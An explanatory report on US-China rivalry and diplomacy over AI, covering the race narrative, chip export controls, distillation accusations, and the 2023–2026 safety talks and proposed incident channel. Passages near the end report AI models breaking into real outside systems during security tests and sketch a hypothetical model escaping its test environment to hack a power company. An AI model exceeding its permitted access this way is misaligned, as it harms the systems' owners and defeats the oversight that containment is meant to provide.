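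The Wolf Amendment, which Congress first passed in April 2011, restricts cooperation more directly. Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House panel handling NASA's budget, cited Chinese espionage and human rights abuses as reasons for the restriction. The amendment forbids NASA to spend money on joint activities with China or Chinese-owned companies, or on hosting official Chinese visitors, unless a law specifically authorizes it. Later versions also allow an activity if NASA consults the FBI and certifies to Congress that the activity will not give China sensitive technology or involve officials known to have violated human rights.

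The amendment is a condition on NASA's annual funding, so it lapses unless Congress renews it. Congress has kept doing so, including for fiscal year 2026. Congress's 1963 ban on a joint Moon landing lasted only three years. Supporters of the Wolf Amendment argue that China's space program is too close to its military for cooperation to be safe. Critics reply that the restriction has not stopped China from building its own space station and landing on the far side of the Moon.

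Officials have sometimes applied the law more broadly than it requires. In 2013 NASA barred Chinese scientists from a conference on distant planets. After other astronomers threatened a boycott, NASA reversed the decision because the law did not cover multilateral meetings. The law has also allowed some safety work. In 2021 NASA and the Chinese space agency exchanged orbital data to keep their spacecraft from colliding around Mars. In October 2025 a NASA official said that the Chinese agency had, for the first time, contacted NASA to warn of a possible satellite collision. The Chinese agency offered to move its own satellite and asked NASA to leave the other where it was.

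## The claim that the United States and China are racing for AI

In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan declaring that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in artificial intelligence and must win it "just like we won the space race" (reprinted with commentary by the think tank CNAS in *Noteworthy*, 2025). The comparison is awkward, because the Soviet Union had no program to land anyone on the Moon when Kennedy announced the American one in 1961. The Chinese government plainly wants to lead in AI, but there is little public evidence that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human ability in nearly all fields.

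People who argue about the race often have different competitions in mind. A race for superintelligence might have a finish line, if the first country to build it could stop all the others. Competition to sell AI products and get people to use them has no finish line, and a country can do well in second place. Military competition falls in between, since a temporary lead could decide a war. The White House now blurs these differences further by using "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

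### From the 2017 plan to the chip controls

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued an AI plan that set goals for three dates. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) provides the plan in English.

| Date | Standing China should reach | Core AI industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | in step with advanced countries | 150 billion | 1 trillion |
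| 2025 | world-leading in some technologies | 400 billion | 5 trillion |
| 2030 | the world's main center of AI innovation | 1 trillion | 10 trillion |

The sums are targets for the size of an industry, not government budgets. Still, Americans who saw the plan as a challenge were right to do so, because the State Council called AI a new focus of international competition, wanted a first-mover advantage for China, and listed national defense among the uses. The State Council also admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It promised laws, ethical rules and a way of assessing AI's security.

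*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), an investigation by the AI policy publication Transformer, dates American alarm to that year. The defense contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon sponsored an article in *The Atlantic* that predicted a contest at least as consequential as the space race.

Congress had created a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which delivered its final report in March 2021. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and its vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary. They wrote in their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." They judged China to be America's equal in many areas of AI and ahead in some applications. They asked for $40 billion for research and perhaps $35 billion for chip factories, and expected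 federal spending to reach hundreds of billions. Work warned that the armed forces could lose their technical advantage within a decade, as Defense One (2021) reported. But the commission thought the country could compete "without ending collaborative AI research," according to the South China Morning Post.

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It did not restrict model weights until a short-lived rule in January 2025, although Transformer lists them among the items restricted in 2022. Several of the officials behind the chip controls had worked on the commission or at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University.

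After OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, some of these officials began to worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sets out the reasoning, which it calls the dominance doctrine. In this doctrine, AI systems first become able to do most AI research themselves, so progress speeds up and the leader pulls away. If a country is three months ahead when AI makes its research ten times as fast, it will make thirty months of progress at the old rate before its rival reaches the same point. The leader then uses its systems to invent weapons and defenses that make its rival's useless. Finally, it forces everyone else to stop.

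In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. According to its website, the commission wanted the Pentagon to give the project a "DX" rating, which puts orders ahead of others when supplies are short. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, January 2025) observed that the idea had not yet had much influence on policy. Most American politicians still wanted a general technological lead over China, which is a different goal from building AGI first.

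Under Trump, the emphasis moved further toward products. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction." David Sacks, then the president's chief adviser on AI, said winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's."

### Who promoted the race

Transformer found that many of the people who warned most loudly about China wanted something from the US government. Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. Palantir's chief executive said either America or its adversaries would "own AI," and the company won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the free world's survival was at stake. He then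 started an investment fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, much of it in chips, energy and data centers.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In its 2025 advice on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times and used the rivalry to argue for data centers, government purchases and looser copyright rules.

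Transformer also has a stake in the story, which it discloses. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is among the organizations that Transformer says shaped Biden's policy. The investigation also draws on a paper its author co-wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor and the best-known critic of the race narrative.

Schmidt, Work, Amodei and Altman have given different reasons for wanting the United States to stay ahead. Schmidt and Work pointed to the Chinese government's use of AI for surveillance and repression, and feared that other governments would copy it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Congress in 2023 that an American pause would hand power "to adversaries who do not share our values," though he also warned in the same testimony that AI could gravely threaten national security within two or three years. Altman argued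 that the United States had to lead because its adversaries would use the technology too.

The companies also disagree about what the race requires. Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip sales, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has called the limits "misguided" and says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world." Each company uses the race to argue for the policy that suits it. This is a reason to distrust their proposals, but it does not show that the rivalry is imaginary. Knowing who stood to gain was also little help in finding out who was right about the missile gap.

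### The evidence for a race

Chinese leaders have described AI in competitive terms for years, and they did not take this framing from the United States. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in 2018 to seize "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies." In April 2025, Xi called AI a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips. The computer scientist Gao Wen, writing in the Communist Party's newspaper that year, called AI the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers."

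Military competition is the least doubtful part of the claim, because no military could ignore a rival's progress in autonomous weapons. In its 2017 plan, China's State Council called for civilian and military researchers to share their results. Pete Hegseth, the American defense secretary, has ordered the armed forces to build AI into a range of systems, saying that "speed wins." Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, reject the idea of a race, but they note that Russia and Ukraine already use drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission.

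China's government also spends public money on AI and plans to supply companies with more computing power and data. The size of this effort is hard to establish. Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index, which put private investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, a ratio of almost twelve to one. These figures leave out state funds, so they understate the Chinese total, but they are difficult to reconcile with Wang's claim that China was spending three times as much.

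The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are trying to build AGI, and Amadori and colleagues count Alibaba among the established companies aiming for superintelligence. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. The race among companies is easier to document because the companies state their goals publicly.

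### The evidence against a race for superintelligence

In a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." Amadori and colleagues quote him accepting as plausible that a leader in AI could at some point make its advantage permanent, but he claims that the Chinese government is not racing for that advantage.

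He and the researcher Kristy Loke made the case again that year in The Wire China. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was near, and that its top leaders had not made it a national goal. The government mainly wanted companies to adopt AI so that the economy would rely less on cheap exports. Its AI+ Initiative, the main national strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government promised only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean the less dramatic "general-purpose AI."

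China's spending and organization also give little sign of a race to build AGI. A state program to build it would need to concentrate a great deal of computing power, and Transformer found no concerted move by Beijing to do so. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of computing's highest honor, the Turing Award, thinks AGI would have to interact with the physical world.

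Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reach a similar conclusion in their October paper, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They find that China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They add that neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and that Washington has repeatedly loosened its own chip controls. More broadly, they argue that a race would be dangerous whoever started it, because the United States could lose, a country that feared falling behind could go to war, or both countries could lose control of what they built.

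These sources are less independent than they look. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote or cowrote two of them and worked with the writer of the Transformer investigation, and Rendall and colleagues rely on his work. But researchers outside this group support the main point. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that Chinese leaders treat AI as a tool for their economic, political and social goals, much as they did six years earlier.

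Whether China's restraint will last is less clear. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese laboratories would be unwise to rely entirely on scale because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. Those constraints can change. In about 1958 the Soviet Union decided to build only a few of its first long-range missiles, and Americans who later learned of this could easily have mistaken a postponement for a lack of interest. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may feel compelled to race if it becomes convinced that the United States is racing.

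Judging by public evidence, Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right that the Chinese government is not racing to build superintelligence. His conclusion does not extend to AI as a whole, because China announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI before most American politicians had taken an interest in it.

### How far behind China is

In 1960 American intelligence agencies tried to count missiles that they could not see. Today many Chinese companies release their models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can download a leading Chinese model, give it the same questions as American models, and compare the scores.

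The results can be expressed as a delay. If a Chinese model released in December matches the score that the best American model first reached in September, it is three months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used test scores to estimate that on December 3 the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American downloadable model was about six months behind. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, 2026) found a wider gap in cybersecurity.

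Abiri uses older figures to argue that no lead in AI lasts. On a site where people vote for the better of two answers, the top American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On one set of mathematics problems, the gap fell from 24.3 percentage points to 1.6 in a year. Part of this narrowing may have come from the tests, because scores bunch together once the best models answer nearly everything correctly. China was still behind almost two years later.

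A three-month delay also leaves a developer further behind when progress is faster. Amadori and colleagues cite an early 2025 finding by METR, which tests AI models, that the length of task a model could complete was doubling every seven months. By November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. A developer three months ahead could handle tasks about 1.3 times as long as its rival could at the earlier rate, and about 1.8 times as long at the later rate.

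The tests cover only models that outsiders can use, and *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 2026) reports that both companies have far more powerful models that they have not released. The American lead could therefore be longer than three months. A Chinese laboratory could also be hiding a stronger model, though it would find this harder with fewer chips. A comparison based on downloadable models can also miss a better Chinese model whose developer keeps the weights private. The tests also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run or whether its army has learned to use them, both of which matter in a race.

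The tests also don't measure intentions. In the late 1950s, American analysts misjudged how many missiles the Soviet Union could fire and, more fundamentally, how many it had decided to build. A three-month delay is equally consistent with a China that is racing with too few chips and one that wants good, cheap models for its factories and is content to follow.

Whether the lead is worth racing for depends mostly on the first step of the dominance doctrine, in which AI soon does most AI research and each advance speeds up the next. If that happens, a three-month lead might be enough. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, because returns to research usually diminish and chips and electricity would still limit the leader. A rival would also enter the same cycle soon afterward. A writer for the Lowy Institute similarly argues that Chinese laboratories are well placed to follow an American breakthrough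 unless it gives a decisive advantage immediately. Nobody can settle this from past technologies, because none of them improved itself.

### The dispute over copying

American officials increasingly attribute China's progress to distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer gets some of the benefit of another company's research without paying for it, but still needs its own chips and engineers. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

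Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges, made through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale," according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official says that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several.

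The distillation accusation only partly supports the race narrative. It is good evidence that Chinese companies want to catch up and will break an American company's rules to do so. But a developer that trains its model on the answers of another developer's model has to wait for the other to advance first. If distillation is the main source of Chinese progress, China is poorly placed to reach superintelligence before the United States.

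It would also mean that the United States cannot easily pull away, since competitors can learn from every model it sells. Arbel and Tokson add that a release is sometimes enough to help competitors even if they copy nothing. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering, and kept its methods secret. Competitors now knew that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a similar model four months later. Meta then reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had done it. Arbel and Tokson concede that some technologies are much harder to copy. The makers of the machines that print the most advanced chips have stayed ahead for decades, because building the machines takes enormous investment and skills that engineers learn only on the job.

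### The chip controls

This difference explains why Washington chose to control chips. It could not stop ideas from spreading, but training a leading model takes a very large number of advanced chips, which are mostly designed by American companies and made in a few factories. Schmidt and Work had pointed out that a single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, produced the vast majority of the most advanced chips. They saw this concentration as an American weakness, and the Biden administration used it to pressure China.

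The policy has since gone back and forth, partly because officials disagree about which race they are in. Every chip sold to China helps a rival if the race is for AGI, but refusing to sell gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market if the race is for market share. Sacks argued that it was better to have Chinese AI running on American chips. The Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chip to China under conditions. But the licensing rule of November 2026 tightened the controls by covering chips that never enter China. Until then, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could rent it over the internet from a data center in another country.

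Abiri argues that the controls have achieved little and may even have sped up Chinese innovation. He cites DeepSeek, which matched o1 after spending about $6 million on training, compared with roughly $100 million for its American competitors, though he concedes that its total development cost was probably much higher. He also cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies, in which those affected by the controls spent more on research and filed more patents. But the study measured the chip companies' effort, so it does not show whether Chinese laboratories had enough chips.

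Other evidence suggests that the controls matter. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign data centers. That forecast may be too gloomy, since companies have reason to exaggerate the harm from rules they dislike. But Ng's account of why Chinese laboratories avoid betting on size also implies that they are short of chips. The controls have probably slowed China's AI development without stopping it.

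The export controls also hinder safety work. The Wire China reports that some American experts think the controls have made it harder to collaborate with China on governing AI. The United States has also put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, on its list of organizations that need special permission to receive American technology. Separately, the international network of AI safety institutes does not include Chinese institutions.

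### Does talk of a race weaken regulation?

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for a bargain in which a government gives up safety rules now for a lead it expects to keep, and plans to deal with the dangers after it has won. Many people have proposed this bargain. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations." OpenAI and Google asked the federal government to override state laws, partly on grounds of national security.

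An argument can be used often without changing anything. Companies opposed regulation long before they worried about China, as Abiri acknowledges, and they might have won or lost the same fights without mentioning China. A better test is whether governments dropped rules they would otherwise have kept, and what reason they gave.

During his campaign, Trump promised to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, and he did so on his first day in office, January 20, 2025. DeepSeek released its new model that same day. Sacks said the model proved Trump right, because the order had hampered American companies without regard for whether China would do the same to its own. The scare provided a justification for a decision Trump had already made.

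California's SB 1047 would have required companies to test their most powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. Opponents warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, but his stated objection was that it singled out large models whether or not people used them in risky settings. The following year, the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters called the ban essential to the race with China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

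California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that make large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois will also require independent audits. The race argument did not prevent any of these laws, though it may have helped make California's milder than SB 1047.

Abiri's claim holds up better for the federal executive. In the Action Plan, the administration gave leadership in AI as its reason for removing "red tape" and told agencies to consider limiting AI funds to states with burdensome rules. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS said this sought an effect similar to that of the ban Congress had just rejected. The clearest case of an official giving the race as his reason for accepting a danger is Hegseth, who told the armed forces that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect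 alignment," meaning a system that does something other than what its makers intended.

The evidence from China is thinner because its officials debate in private. In July 2023 the government dropped a proposal to license every generative AI service in advance, along with an accuracy requirement that developers could not have met. Abiri connects these changes to the race. But the government kept its security assessments and its rules about political content, and it also had an ordinary economic reason to avoid holding back a new industry.

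American statements may affect the Chinese debate more directly. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant pointed to its first line, about a race for global dominance, and said it made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

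## US-China talks on AI safety, 2023 to 2026

The United States and China have held official talks about the dangers of AI in two periods. The first began in November 2023, under Joe Biden, and produced one meeting of officials and one sentence about nuclear weapons. The second began in May 2026, under Trump, and by September it had produced plans for a regular dialogue and an incident channel. Trump opposes most AI regulation, but he has agreed to more standing contact with Beijing about AI than Biden did.

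### From Bletchley to Lima

In November 2023 Britain invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. China and the United States joined 26 other countries and the European Union in declaring that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration did not commit them to any specific action. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading companies to test new models before release. Two weeks later Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed to open official talks on AI.

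US and Chinese officials held only one round of talks on AI, in Geneva on May 14, 2024. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and that the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as climate talks had once done, while the United States wanted a specialized channel for managing risk.

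The two governments found it easier to agree on general principles. In 2024 China cosponsored an American resolution at the United Nations on safe and trustworthy AI, and the United States cosponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries use the technology. At a second AI summit, in Seoul that May, the Chinese company Zhipu made the same voluntary safety commitments as OpenAI and Google. China's government attended but did not sign the ministers' statement.

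On November 16, 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither leader made his restraint conditional on the other's. The United States had adopted the policy two years earlier and had been urging China to do the same, so it gave up nothing. Neither country can check from outside how much the other's nuclear forces rely on AI, so compliance depends on each government's own interest in keeping to the statement.

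### The Paris summit

At the third AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025, the United States refused to sign a statement that about sixty countries, including China, had accepted. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI and warned them against depending on authoritarian governments for technology.

The refusal set back multilateral work, but it is weak evidence that rivalry with China caused the setback. The Paris statement contained little about safety, Britain refused to sign it too, and Vance aimed much of his speech at European regulation. That July, days after the American AI Action Plan came out, China proposed a world AI cooperation organization headquartered in Shanghai, but the United States did not take up the idea. The two governments spent much of the year in a trade war and are not known to have held any official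 talks on AI safety.

### What brought them back

MacCarthy and Schonander date the change to April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release it publicly. Companies in China and the United States run much of the same software, so a criminal with such a model could attack both countries. After Trump visited Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two governments would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep such models from "nonstate actors." On May 19 China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue.

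Mythos also showed how little the two countries were willing to share. Anthropic gave selected organizations access to the model so they could repair their systems. The program grew to 150 organizations in 15 countries, but none was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that Chinese access might be useful for defense, but they want it kept off the agenda because it is now what the industry analyst Paul Triolo calls "politically radioactive" in Washington.

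The leaders probably talked about AI because of the danger, but they were talking at all partly because both wanted a friendly summit after the trade war and a dialogue required little of them. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that the United States had recently sanctioned Chinese satellite and oil companies over Iran, and that the White House had accused Chinese organizations in a memo of stealing American AI. Trump still went to Beijing. In a Chinese assessment, Fudan University (2026) credited the meeting with putting AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue.

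Accidents that summer gave the two governments another reason to talk. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems. These incidents came too late to explain the agreement in May. They may help explain why American officials wanted an incident channel by September, although no official is on record as saying so.

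That month Amodei published an essay calling for AI development to slow down. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that he wanted the United States to keep its chip restrictions and hold back China's progress, but also thought "global pacing will require cooperation with China." China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" in response, and the state-run newspaper Global Times called his ideas a "Cold War playbook." The two proposals may seem consistent to an American who believes that a lead gives the United States room to slow down safely, but to officials in Beijing, they amounted to asking China to help keep itself in second place.

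### New York and Washington

American and Chinese officials discussed AI on September 20 during a round of trade negotiations in New York. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. China's commerce ministry described the session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The two countries had already discussed AI outside that mechanism, at the Geneva meeting two years earlier.

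Xi then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. As it ended, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that there was no formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published a list of outcomes that included a dialogue and an incident channel, and China published its own list the next day. The table compares the American wording, as Stan reports it, with that in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

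| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | exchange views on risks and benefits | exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | by November 2026 | in November 2026 |
| Incidents | a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
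| Choice of term | both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | no mention of such an agreement |

The two accounts are so similar that officials must have negotiated most of the wording together. Both refer to the "next" exchange, which implies that the two governments counted the New York session as the first. The obvious difference is what they call the technology. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an order on September 29 replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," while Chinese officials kept saying AI. The difference would matter only if someone took the American term literally, since an accident with an ordinary model would not involve superintelligence in the usual sense.

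Chinese officials described the result more warmly than American officials did. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders had also agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI," according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). That promise does not appear in China's list of outcomes. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, welcomed the dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance."

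### What the incident channel is for

Suppose an American company is testing a model's hacking skills, and the model gets out of its test environment and breaks into the computers of a power company in Guangdong. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to American servers. It looks like an American cyberattack, and Chinese officials have to decide within hours whether to treat it as one. If the American government has already called to say that the intrusion was an accident and to explain which system the model entered and how to shut it out, the officials have a reason to wait, and the power company can make its repairs sooner.

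Bessent similarly said in a speech on November 10 that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems," according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone." The 1963 hotline was for leaders, who needed it only once a crisis had started. An AI channel would have to work earlier and at a lower level, between people who understand the systems.

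The two governments have not said publicly what would count as an incident. If the threshold is low, the channel will fill with minor failures, and each report will give a rival information about what American or Chinese models can do and where their safeguards are weak. If the threshold is high, warnings will come after most of the damage. Governments can report only the accidents they know about, and the company that built the model will usually know first, so the officials running the channel would also need an arrangement with companies.

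Models that anyone can download also complicate incident warnings. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent wants each side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all of China's models are open and that users can change them without the developer's knowledge. If a criminal in a third country uses an altered Chinese model to attack an American hospital, Beijing may know less about it than Washington does. A rule making each government responsible for its companies' models would then require Beijing to send the warning, even though it would be less able to do so than Washington.

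Neither government has said who would staff the channel. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American agencies or groups of agencies with some part in governing advanced AI, from the National Security Agency to the Treasury, and finds that none is clearly responsible for testing models or negotiating with other countries about the models' risks. China divides the work among at least as many bodies. It is currently unclear in both capitals whom an official should contact if a warning arrives at night.

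A receiving government's duties after an alert are also undecided. It might have to acknowledge the message, pass it to the companies at risk, or hold off on retaliation for a fixed period, or it might have no duties at all. Without such duties, a government can ignore the message. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defense ministers. China declined, and no rule required either country to answer the telephone line that already existed between them.

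In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose settling these points through a standing body in which the two countries would agree on definitions of AI incidents, routinely exchange information, write procedures for notifying each other, and review incidents afterward. Technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists would take part. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss dangerous encounters at sea and in the air.

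The regular meetings are the best part of this proposal, because officials can use them to settle definitions that they would dispute in an emergency. But a government can also cut off such meetings, as China did with the maritime talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan. Those talks did not resume until 2024. The AI channel would be vulnerable to the same kind of retaliation unless the two governments agreed to keep it open during disputes, which neither has promised to do. They did agree in September that their militaries would sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication, so a different office might handle a military accident involving AI.

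### Shenzhen and after

In a November speech, Bessent raised expectations for the next leaders' meeting by saying he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This was more definite than the exchange of views promised in September. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported the plan along with his warning that the two countries would keep competing.

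On November 19, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination on AI safety and Trump spoke against global regulation (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). These positions are less opposed than they sound, since countries can coordinate on safety without a global regulator, and Trump's officials had proposed the incident channel. The official Chinese account from Xinhua does not mention any remarks by Trump on AI.

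The next day Bessent said the two leaders had reached a more specific agreement, that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions," according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's account mentions human control of AI in general, not military operations, so Bessent's statement is the only public evidence for this agreement.

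Bessent's wording was also looser than the wording in Lima. He said that a human must be "involved" in launching a major military operation. An officer who approves a machine's list of targets is involved in some sense, and a single drone that picks its own target might not count as a major operation. Both militaries could probably keep every autonomous weapon they are developing without breaking the rule as he described it.

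It is unclear whether the dialogue session planned for November took place. On November 17 EconoTimes still described the talks as due. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's remarks on his return mention a separate session. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the session. If so, there was little time to compare test methods, since the leaders met for only an hour and also discussed Iran and trade.

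Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they also have to decide the future of their tariff truce. The summit itself is unlikely to produce rules for AI. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported that the United States had thinned out the agenda, and American officials have asked the G20 not to govern AI. Any progress on AI would have to come from the two leaders. *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, quotes analysts who think the new American chip restrictions will test the goodwill between them.

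### Unofficial dialogues

Scientists and former officials began discussing these subjects before their governments did. In 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing started a dialogue on AI and national security that covered how to keep AI from endangering nuclear command systems. Since October 2023 leading researchers from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, have met in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed limits on AI systems, including a ban on copying or improving themselves without human approval. In Venice that September they called on countries to prepare together for AI emergencies.

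No official has traced the Lima statement or the incident channel to these meetings. The statement did follow years of unofficial talks about nuclear command, and the channel resembles part of what the scientists asked for in Venice, but the idea of a warning line was already familiar from the Cold War. The governments have not put the researchers' limits on dangerous systems, which would have affected what companies could build, on their agenda.

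Diplomats call a meeting Track 1.5 when officials attend alongside private participants. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026) describes one held on August 25, which the Communist Party's International Department organized with the Asia Society, an American nonprofit. About forty people attended. The Chinese participants included government officials, while the Americans came from business and policy circles. AI was one of six subjects for cooperation, which also included healthcare and food security. A meeting this broad can keep people acquainted, but it is not suited to working out how to report an AI model that is out of control.

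### Supporters and doubters

MacCarthy and Schonander propose keeping the talks narrow, with technical experts regularly exchanging methods for testing models and reducing a short list of risks, including cyberattacks, help with making weapons, and errors that could damage essential services. Neither side would have to give anything up in return for what the other did, an arrangement they call "parallel," a term borrowed from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. The talks would exclude chip controls, access to American models and China's policy of releasing its models openly.

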